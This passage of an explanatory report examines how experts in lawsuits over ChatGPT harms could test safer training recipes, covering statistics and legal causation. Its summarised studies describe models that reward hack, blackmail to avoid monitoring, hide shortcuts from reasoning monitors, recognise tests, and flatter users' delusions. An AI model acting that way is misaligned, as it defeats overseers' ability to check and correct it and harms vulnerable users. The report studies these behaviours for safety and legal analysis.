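If the family proposes reducing the weight of users' approval rather than removing it, the expert has to train a model at the reduced weight, because results at full weight and at zero may not predict the result in between. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and computer code with hidden security flaws. Averaged over all their questions, one kind of bad answer became steadily more common as the share of flawed code rose, but on some individual questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of several shares to check that this was not chance. Halving the weight of a harmful signal may therefore remove more or less than half of the harm.

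### Replaying the user's own conversation

Standard test conversations show how a model responds to users in general. In replay testing, the expert gives the original and retrained models the injured user's real conversation up to a chosen message, samples perhaps 500 replies from each, and counts the harmful ones. One reply from each model would prove little, because the reply the user received was one of many that GPT-4o could have given.

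The expert has to reconstruct all the text the model received at that moment, including the system prompt OpenAI was using that day and any stored memories. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software may have dropped the early part of a very long conversation. If the expert restores the dropped text or leaves out the memories, the test will use different input from what the model received.

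Either side could cheat by choosing where to cut the conversation. The family would prefer the points where the control does worst, and OpenAI would prefer those where the two models do equally well. They could instead agree in advance to use every twentieth message, plus a few that each side picks.

Rare harmful replies are also hard to measure. Suppose the control encourages suicide in 2 of 500 replies and the alternative in none. A model that encouraged suicide in 0.6% of its replies would have about a 5% chance of producing no such reply in 500, so the result doesn't show that the alternative recipe solved the problem.

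The copied text also contains GPT-4o's own earlier replies. By the 400th message, both models are continuing a long conversation in which the assistant has agreed with the user, so both will tend to keep agreeing. Late cut-off points therefore probably understate the benefit of a safer recipe, but early ones may come before the conversation turned dangerous.

The most serious limit is that a different reply from the model would have changed what the user did next. If ChatGPT had questioned Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicions in the first week, he might have calmed down, argued with it, or switched to another chatbot.

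An expert could go further by having another AI model play the user. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this in *Shallow Beliefs* to hold conversations of several messages with the models they were testing. In a court case, the weakness is that the simulated user behaves as its instructions and training lead it to, not as Soelberg would have. The expert could use several simulated users, some stubborn and some easily reassured, and report all the results. If the alternative recipe led to safer conversations with all of them, the family's argument would be more persuasive, but a jury should still treat the conversations as illustrations.

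### Training models to be warm

The families complain about GPT-4o's humanlike warmth as well as its flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether training a model to be warm also makes it agree with false beliefs. They first reported the experiment in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and *Nature* published the final version as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

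The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Four were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The fifth was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then asked each warm model and its original version the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

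The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrongly, depending on the subject. The warm models made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
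| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user writes that he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, and the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

Any extra fine-tuning might damage a model, so these figures alone don't show that warmth was the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a "cold" style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained more models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than those of the original models to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. In the 2025 version, the researchers trained only two open models on the cold replies. The *Nature* version adds a cold GPT-4o, which makes the study much more useful in the ChatGPT cases.

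OpenAI could still challenge the comparison between the warm and cold models. The researchers used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the open models, but not for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's service doesn't fully reveal its settings or allow full control of them. They set the multiplier that controls the size of each training adjustment to 0.25 for the warm GPT-4o and 0.1 for the cold one, whose training was less stable. Perhaps the cold GPT-4o made fewer mistakes partly because its training changed it less. The open models weaken this objection because their cold versions also made fewer mistakes than their warm ones, with matched settings. The researchers also acknowledge that their warm and cold texts may differ in more than warmth.

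The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length, their error rate on plain questions was still 7 points higher on average. A developer that relied on the standard tests would probably not have noticed the problem.

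For a family, the experiment is strong evidence that a change in style can make GPT-4o more likely to agree with a false belief. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on conversations like these. The researchers added warmth to OpenAI's finished model, whereas a family would want to know what happens when warmth is left out of the original training. Most of the questions also had clear factual answers, and the researchers report only early evidence that warm models are too affirming when people ask for personal advice. The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is well above the 7.4-point average on plain questions, so an expert who quotes it will probably be cross-examined about which conditions it describes.

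A family that proposes a plainer, less emotional GPT-4o as the safer alternative can cite the study's cold models. The study gives less support to proposals for a warm but honest model, which the researchers only suggest for future work, for example by training on responses in which skilled therapists disagree kindly with people.

### Changing the instructions given during training

A small change to a training recipe can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the change. Some of the best evidence comes from research on reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might make its program quit before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

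In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned such shortcuts on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. According to Jose and Stastny, the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to undermine human oversight. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour misalignment. The team then changed the training instructions to describe the shortcuts as acceptable. The models still took shortcuts, but the wider misalignment did not develop.

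The usual explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking the rules learns to be an assistant that breaks rules. If its instructions permit the shortcut, taking it no longer implies anything about the assistant's character.

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because the company has not released its models or coding tasks. Jose and Stastny, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built their own version using Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose 103 coding problems and altered the tests so that correct programs would fail. They then compared three kinds of training, with five runs of each:

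- In the first, the instructions described the shortcuts without calling them acceptable. The models learned to take shortcuts almost every time, and their misalignment rose.
- In the second, the instructions added sentences such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The models still took shortcuts, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to.
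- In the third, the researchers closed the loopholes. These models did not learn to take shortcuts and showed less misalignment than those in the first group.

The misalignment score was an average of ten measures. One came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop its owners from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for misconduct.

This is close to the design an expert would want in court. Only a few words in the instructions changed, while the coding problems and scoring method stayed the same, and the third group showed what happened without the shortcuts. The change would also have cost very little, but it may not work on every model. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from it using different open models.

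The experiments don't measure whether a model encourages suicide or supports delusions. They would help a family show that the wording of training instructions can have broad effects, but not that different wording would have protected Adam Raine. The models also kept taking the shortcuts. If the reward directly encourages the harmful behaviour, as the families say it does with flattery, the expert needs a change that reduces that behaviour and not only its side effects.

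### Comparing checkpoints from one run

If a developer saved checkpoints during training, an expert can compare them without repeating the training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. Its authors came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models. The project shows that OpenAI can let outsiders study its checkpoints, which weakens any claim that it can't do so safely.

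Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning had made o3 more inclined to do whatever it believed would earn a reward. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the system grading the model rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would help it finish a coding task.

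The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint was simply better at learning from the documents, using other pairs of conflicting preferences, all about harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over anyone else's. Its behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and European law. A general improvement in learning from documents should have made the model favour one side more strongly in those conflicts too. However, the evidence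 was weaker and more mixed in two of the four main sets of tasks.

The o3 run in the study had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. An expert on GPT-4o would need checkpoints from the version in the case.

Even with those checkpoints, the stage at which a behaviour appears may not be the best one to change. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that open models learned to take shortcuts when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning data contained examples of them. The behaviour then resurfaced and got worse during reinforcement learning. An expert who compared only the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning might blame that stage, although cleaning the earlier data might have worked better.

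Evidence from timing is more convincing when the timing varies between runs. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment rose at about the time the models learned to take shortcuts, and it did not rise in the runs where they never learned to. This makes it less likely that misalignment and shortcut-taking both increased just because the models had trained for longer.

An early checkpoint is rarely a reasonable alternative design by itself. It may flatter users less, but it will also lack the skills the model gained later in training. The family would still have to propose a training recipe that kept those skills.

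### Using an open model as a stand-in

If the court denies access to GPT-4o's weights, an expert can test both recipes on an open-weight model but then has to justify applying the result to GPT-4o, which differs from that model in size, training data and recipe.

The direction of an effect probably carries over to another model better than its size does. Højmark and colleagues also studied two open models after further training that taught them to take shortcuts. In one test, the average influence of the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model. Suppose an expert found that a safer recipe cut endorsements of delusions in an open model from 12 to 5 per 1,000 replies. The expert could reasonably say the same change would probably have helped GPT-4o, but shouldn't give a jury those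 figures as an estimate for GPT-4o. Even the direction can fail to carry over, as the conflicting results about changed instructions show.

It is much better to run the experiment on models of several sizes than on just one. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training increased errors in all five of their models, from 8 billion parameters upwards. If they had tested only the smallest, which also lost general knowledge, OpenAI could have argued that errors increased only because the model was too weak to handle the training. If an effect holds steady or grows as models get larger, it is more reasonable to expect it in an even larger model.

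The expert should use as much of OpenAI's own data as the court allows. A public dataset of human ratings might look similar but come from users who more often give flattery low ratings. Even small differences may matter, since 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough to teach the models in Khalifa and Khan's study a bad habit.

The expert should also use the same kind of training as the step being tested. In fine-tuning, a model often learns from text that people or other models wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own replies. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers, under instructions meant to contain the damage, and found that less misalignment remained when the examples came from the model itself. To show the effect of a reward signal, the expert shouldn't rely on a fine-tuning experiment alone.

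Before any of this, the stand-in has to show the harmful behaviour under the original recipe. It also helps to check a prediction against GPT-4o itself. If the stand-in flatters lonely users much more than others, for example, the expert could look for the same pattern in GPT-4o's saved conversations. The warmth study checked more directly by training GPT-4o alongside the open models, and it found the same tendency. Existing customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could try something similar before the service closes.

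### When a safer result is false

A retrained model can do better in tests without being safer. The most obvious example is a model that refuses every question. It would never write a harmful reply, so the expert has to measure lost usefulness separately.

A recipe may change what a model writes about its behaviour without changing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google did not use for any released model. The training penalised signs of shortcuts in the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the proportion of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

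Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. An expert who searched only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the amount of language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

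A penalty for flattery could fail in the same way. The model might stop telling a user that he is brilliant but still help him plan his life around a delusion. People scoring the replies should therefore judge whether the model supports the delusion, whatever tone it uses.

A problem can also disappear from standard tests but return in particular situations. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers like computer code, the rate rose to 22.3%. They also trained models on the flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Those models could also pass the standard tests but misbehave when the prompt contained something related to code.

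The same study found this weakness in models trained with changed instructions. A system prompt that resembled the training instructions could bring the misalignment back, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was smaller when the models learned from their own replies or from examples that included reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's training. So the remedy may still be worthwhile, but finding no misalignment on ordinary questions isn't enough to prove that it is.

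For GPT-4o, the expert should include test conversations that resemble both the suspect training data and the user's own chats. If OpenAI had added thousands of short, careful exchanges about suicide to its data, the model might have answered a direct question well but returned to its earlier behavior during a long, intimate conversation, which a test made up of direct questions would miss.

A change that looks successful when first tested can also fail after later training. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. The model then expressed that view consistently, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, the models trained this way had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to reward hack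 without training on the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result for character training, which is meant to give a model lasting rules or values. After three stages of it, the open model gpt-oss-20b still learned to take shortcuts in later reinforcement learning. OpenAI could cite this result against an expert who proposed teaching GPT-4o better values but never tested whether they lasted through the rest of training.

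Finally, a model may behave better because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples in which models noticed that a task was comparing users' wishes with a grader's, and followed the users' wishes because they thought the evaluators wanted that. The examples were picked by hand, so they don't show how often this happens. A model's written reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

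If an alternative recipe makes a model better at spotting tests, it could improve the expert's results without helping any user. Replay testing reduces this risk because a real user wrote the messages with no test in mind. The expert can also prepare two versions of each invented conversation, one that reads like an exam and one with the typos and changes of subject of ordinary chats. If the alternative recipe beats the original by much more in the exam version, at least part of the gain probably comes from the model recognising the test.

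## Whether a training result would have repeated

Suppose an expert trains one model with the original recipe and one with the alternative, and the second model writes half as many harmful replies. OpenAI can fairly ask whether the expert would get the same result again. Because training involves chance, some of the improvement may be luck. To find out how much, the expert has to train several models with each recipe.

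### Why one recipe gives different models

Training software randomly picks the starting parameters before the first stage, shuffles the data and, in reinforcement learning, samples the replies that the scoring system rates. The random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much a small language model's prediction error varied between training runs. The standard deviation, or how far the error typically fell from its average, was 0.0076 across five runs that changed only the starting parameters, 0.0072 across five that changed only the data order, and 0.0082 across five that changed both. Changing either one alone produced nearly as much variation as changing both, so fixing only one removes little of the variation.

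Even with the same seed, a training run can give a different result because chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the sum. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it there. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers at once, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how much other work they are doing. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), such differences have moved one model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points and can make two otherwise identical training runs produce meaningfully different models. Reinforcement learning is affected most, because one program writes the replies and another adjusts the model, and rounding can make them calculate different probabilities for the same word.

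An expert may not be able to remove the effect of chance by using the same seed for both recipes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training, copied a network and changed as little as one parameter in the copy. When they made this change early in training, the two networks reliably ended up different. A changed reward signal disturbs training far more than one altered parameter does, so chance soon affects the two recipes differently even if they share a seed. Models that had already been through a first stage of training were much more stable, which helps an expert who starts from a late checkpoint. But their stability varied between tasks, and more first-stage training sometimes reduced it.

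Developers can eliminate the variation that comes from hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that gives bit-for-bit identical results with little loss of speed. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on such a system and kept everything, an expert could recreate the deployed model exactly. That would settle arguments about whether the control was a faithful copy, but it would not show whether the recipe usually produces such a model, because an exact repeat also reproduces whatever happened by chance in the original run.

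A finished model's replies also vary, because the software normally picks each word partly at random. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite a finding from *The Instability of Safety* (2025) that random sampling changed whether models refused on roughly a quarter of prompts. Setting the software to always pick the most probable word doesn't fully solve this, because the number of other requests the chips are handling can still affect how they round numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a fix that produced identical replies 1,000 times in a row, with a slowdown that engineers later cut from about 62% to 34%. An expert rarely needs this fix, because collecting more replies from each model averages out this kind of randomness.

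### How much safety behaviour varies

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it can lead to many models that do equally well on the standard tests but differ in ways those tests don't measure. Models that differ only in their seed can have nearly the same accuracy and still disagree about individual cases or show different biases.

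The differences are not always large. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten training runs at each of five model sizes and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. But those were base models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and then sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%, though some of that gap came from chance in sampling the replies. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so a single run would have been enough to find the direction of the effect, but its estimate of the size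 could have been well off.

When an effect is less consistent, a single run can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether it exists. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with just one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure version scored worse than the secure one by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with the first seed and by 2.06 points with the second. Only the second difference was statistically significant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and may partly reflect superficial features of the training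 data.

The timing of the harm can also vary with the random seed. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's larger models, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If a plaintiff had proposed stopping the training at step 20, that alternative would have worked with the first seed and failed with the second.

*Why2Speak* (2026) is particularly relevant to families who blame a reward signal. It trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measured how far the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the direction depended on the seed. With the faithful-reasoning reward, they were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The results varied more between runs than between rewards, so an expert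 who had trained one model with each reward could have concluded that either was better.

To find where the variation comes from, Chang and colleagues trained three base models on each of 25 first-stage datasets, then put every base model through the same post-training with two seeds, which gave them 150 models. They measured how often each model answered harmful requests. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the particular first-stage run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%. When the researchers ranked two datasets using one model from each, the result disagreed with the ranking based on the average of all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time.

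The breakdown is mildly encouraging for an expert on GPT-4o. If the family blames something in post-training, the expert can start every run from OpenAI's own base model, which leaves only the smallest of the three sources of variation. If the family blames the first-stage data, the expert needs several new base models for each recipe, and reusing the original seed is no substitute for them. When Chang and colleagues repeated a first-stage run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new models matched the old ones in which requests they refused only slightly more than models with different seeds did. Their models were small, with at most 1 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for GPT-4o.

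The stage of training at which the expert measures also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes an experiment in which six versions of a model received the same post-training, with three seeds. The versions differed only in the last part of their first-stage data. They refused harmful requests at similar rates after fine-tuning, but clear differences appeared after training on people's preferences between replies.

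Even good studies often rely on single runs. When Højmark and colleagues measured how often o3 broke its promise, each figure came from one fine-tuned copy. They did repeat one setting five times with different samples of documents, using an earlier version of their method. They describe this as evidence of stability, not a full estimate of the variation. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one they found at the late checkpoint, but it could easily explain a gap of five points between single runs.

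### An invented experiment with five runs of each recipe

Suppose an expert trains each recipe five times and measures the percentage of replies that are harmful in a fixed set of dangerous conversations. These numbers are invented:

| Run | Original recipe | Alternative recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 3.6% |
| Average | 8.8% | 4.0% |

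The averages differ by 4.8 percentage points. The standard deviations are about 1.04 points for the original recipe and 1.47 for the alternative. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference, is the square root of (1.04² ÷ 5 + 1.47² ÷ 5), or about 0.8 points. With so few runs, the expert multiplies this by about 2.35 to get a 95% interval, which runs from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The alternative recipe is almost certainly safer, but the expert can't say precisely by how much.

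If the expert had trained only the second pair of models, the improvement would have been 0.9 points, and OpenAI could have called the alternative recipe nearly useless. If the expert had trained only the third pair, the improvement would have been 7.4 points, and the family could have said the recipe prevented almost three-quarters of harmful replies.

Collecting more replies from those single models would only have made the mistake look more certain. With 10,000 replies from each, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6 points for the second pair and from 6.7 to 8.1 for the third. Neither contains the average improvement of 4.8. Pooling the replies from all ten models would be a similar error. It would shrink the interval to between 4.5 and 5.1 points by treating 50,000 replies from five models as 50,000 independent tests of the recipe, when each training run should count as one test.

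Jose and Stastny report this properly. The error bars on their main chart come from pooled samples, but in an appendix they list every run separately and test the main comparisons run by run. In one comparison, four models trained on the invented documents about reward hacking all had higher misalignment scores than five models trained without them. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. If the documents made no difference, each division would be equally likely, so the chance that the four models trained on them would have the four highest scores would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%.

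In the invented experiment, every alternative model is also safer than every original one. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and two of them separate the scores this completely, one in each direction, which also gives 0.8%. With three runs of each recipe there would be only 20 ways, so luck alone would produce a perfect separation 10% of the time. An expert using this test at the usual 5% level needs at least four runs of each recipe.

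Detecting a smaller effect takes many more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between their recipes. When they retrained one recipe with only the seed changed, its score moved by 7.7 points, more than any difference they had been trying to explain. Each recipe needs roughly 2 × (3.24 × *s* ÷ *d*)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *d* is the difference to detect, and 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect and 40 for a smaller one, but lacked the resources for either. With the spread in the invented experiment, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about nine runs of each recipe, and a 1-point improvement about 34.

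It would be wrong for the family's expert to leave out the alternative model that scored 6.5%, even though the other four average 3.4%, unless something had clearly broken during the run. One of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs also came out far below the other two, and they suspected that the recipe occasionally fails more than they suspected ordinary variation. If a recipe fails one time in five, a developer using it would have faced that risk too.

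### The chance that this injury would have been avoided

A family has to connect the experiment to one person. In the invented experiment, the original recipe gives 88 harmful replies in every 1,000 and the alternative gives 40. If all 40 come in conversations where the original would also have given a harmful reply, the alternative avoids 48 of the original 88, or about 55%. If some of the 40 are new failures in other conversations, it avoids more than 48, so about 55% is the minimum share avoided.

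Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so 55% barely passes. The share exceeds one half only if the alternative recipe cuts the rate of harmful replies by more than half. If we treat the 8.8% as exact, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 33% (a difference of 2.9 points) to about 76%. If the expert had trained only one model with each recipe, 6 of the 25 possible pairs of models would have given a share below one half.

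OpenAI would probably argue that the family hasn't proved its case because the interval extends so far below 50%. But requiring the whole 95% interval to be above 50% would hold the family to a much higher standard than civil law does. If the averages and the spread stayed the same, the expert would need about 60 runs of each recipe to meet that requirement. A jury that accepts the experiment could reasonably use the best estimate, while keeping in mind how close it is to 50%.

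The 55% figure also assumes, among other things, that the user's conversations resemble the test conversations. A recipe that avoids 80% of harmful replies in short chats and 20% in very long ones could average 55%, but 20% would be the right figure for someone who talked to ChatGPT for months. The expert can check this by reporting results separately for different kinds of conversation, or by replaying the user's own. A replay also needs models from several training runs, because models from the same recipe can have similar overall rates and still fail in different conversations.

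The calculation also assumes that one harmful reply caused the injury and that avoiding that reply would have prevented it. This is doubtful for a very long conversation, which may well contain harmful replies under either training recipe.

Finally, the user talked to one particular model, whose rate of harmful replies may differ from the average of the five. If OpenAI still has the deployed model and it gives harmful replies 10.2% of the time, the share avoided becomes 61%. If it gives them 7.4% of the time, the share falls to 46%, and the family would lose on this measure. Using the deployed model's own rate makes sense if the expert has copied the original recipe closely. OpenAI never trained the alternative, so the average over several runs is the fairest estimate of its rate.

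### Doubled risk in toxic-exposure cases

Courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. If people who took a drug have more than twice the usual rate of an illness, more than half of their cases are in excess of the usual number, so the drug probably caused any given case. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, includes decisions by federal courts in Arizona, New York and California that considered this threshold in suits over breast implants. In the invented experiment, the original recipe's rate is 2.2 times the alternative's, which is above that threshold.

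Texas is particularly strict. Its Supreme Court adopted the doubled-risk approach in *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997) and returned to it in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza* (2011), a case about the painkiller Vioxx in which Hecht wrote the court's opinion. Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with a long history of heart disease, had died of a heart attack less than a month after he began taking the drug. According to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011), plaintiffs who rely on epidemiological evidence need two independent studies showing a doubled risk in people who used the product in circumstances substantially similar to the plaintiff's.

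If a Texas court applied that rule to a chatbot, ten training runs by one expert would probably count as a single study, so the family would want another team to repeat the experiment. In *Burford v. Howmet Aerospace Inc*, the Texas Court of Appeals quoted a trial judge in an asbestos case who described the requirement as a doubling of the risk "within a 95% statistical probability". The invented experiment passes if that means a best estimate above 2 and an interval that excludes the possibility of no effect, but it fails if the whole interval has to be above 2.

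Judges disagree about the rule itself. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific*, another asbestos case, the court set aside a jury's verdict because the family had not shown the level of exposure that would double the risk. A separate opinion at the Texas Supreme Court (2014) objected that science had shown that even low exposure is enough to cause the disease, and that the majority had confused two different kinds of proof. A family suing over a chatbot could similarly argue that if its saved conversations show directly how ChatGPT reinforced a delusion, the family shouldn't need statistics about other conversations to prove causation.

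Doubled risk can also mislead when an exposure hastens an illness that would have come anyway. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes how serious this problem is, noting that researchers can calculate risks separately for each period after exposure. An expert on chatbots could do the same. Both recipes might eventually produce a model that endorses a user's delusion, but after 40 messages with the original and 400 with the alternative. Counting only whether it ever happens would hide a delay that might have given the user's family time to step in.

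The family's evidence has one advantage over drug studies because the expert decides which recipe each model gets, whereas people who take a drug may differ from those who don't. But the expert counts harmful replies, while studies of Vioxx could count heart attacks, so the family would still need other evidence that such replies injure people.

### Training several models and choosing the safest

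Variation between runs can also support the family's case. If OpenAI's original recipe sometimes produces a safer model by chance, the family could argue that OpenAI should have trained several models and released the safest. Scholars of discrimination law have studied this kind of argument closely.

Under American civil rights law, a lender or employer may have to justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. If it justifies the practice, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have met the same business need with less harm to that group. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke et al., 2024) points out that equally accurate models often differ in how they treat such groups. It argues that before companies use a model, they should have to make a reasonable search for a less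 discriminatory one, because they have the data and already try many versions during development.

Black and colleagues cite the lender Upstart, which let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white ones, then tried different combinations of its inputs and found versions that performed comparably with less disparity. The duty that Black and colleagues propose is not settled law, and courts have disagreed about who must prove that an alternative existed and how much it may cost. The proposal resembles California's rule in *Barker*, which also puts the burden on the party with the technical knowledge.

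The danger is that a plaintiff can search for models after the harm and pick whichever happens to look best. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this is almost always possible. In an extreme case, a rule could memorise the right answers for past loan applicants and approve everyone who applied later. It would look perfectly accurate on the old data and approve every group at the same rate on the new data, but no sensible lender would use it.

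Laufer and colleagues give a more realistic example in which two models look the same in all the company's tests. The company picks one, and data from real applicants later shows that the other would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court deciding whether the company did something wrong should judge the models on what the company could have measured before release. The later data is useful for changing what the company does in future.

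The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot. Suppose each new model trained with OpenAI's original recipe has a 30% chance of handling Adam Raine's conversations safely. An expert who trains ten models would have a 97% chance of getting at least one that does. That model would prove very little, because OpenAI could not have identified it by testing on conversations that had not yet happened.

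To make the argument fairly, the expert would specify a procedure that OpenAI could have followed before release: train five models, test them all on a fixed set of conversations about suicide and delusions, discard any that are much less useful, and release the safest. The expert would follow those steps before looking at the injured user's conversations, and only then replay those conversations. Ideally the expert would repeat the whole procedure several times, since luck also affects which model is chosen.

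In one experiment, Laufer and colleagues retrained a simple model of people's incomes up to 100 times and chose the version with the least disparity on one set of data. The chosen versions also tended to have less disparity on fresh data, with no loss of usefulness. But the more versions the researchers trained, the less likely they were to have picked the one that was truly best. An expert should therefore measure the chosen chatbot again on new conversations, because its first score was probably partly due to good luck.

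Choosing the safest of several models also requires a test for the relevant problem. Before OpenAI added its release test for sycophancy, it would have had no reliable way to pick the least flattering of five versions of GPT-4o. If the injury happened before then, the family would have to argue that OpenAI should have had both the test and the extra models. The test may matter more, since it could also have exposed a problem with the training recipe.

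How much the extra models would have helped depends on how widely the runs vary. In the invented experiment, the safest of the five original models still gives harmful replies 7.4% of the time, only 16% below the average. If the rates follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the tests always identify the safest model, the expected results are:

| Models trained with the original recipe | Expected harmful-reply rate of the safest |
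|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 7.2% |
| 60 | 6.4% |

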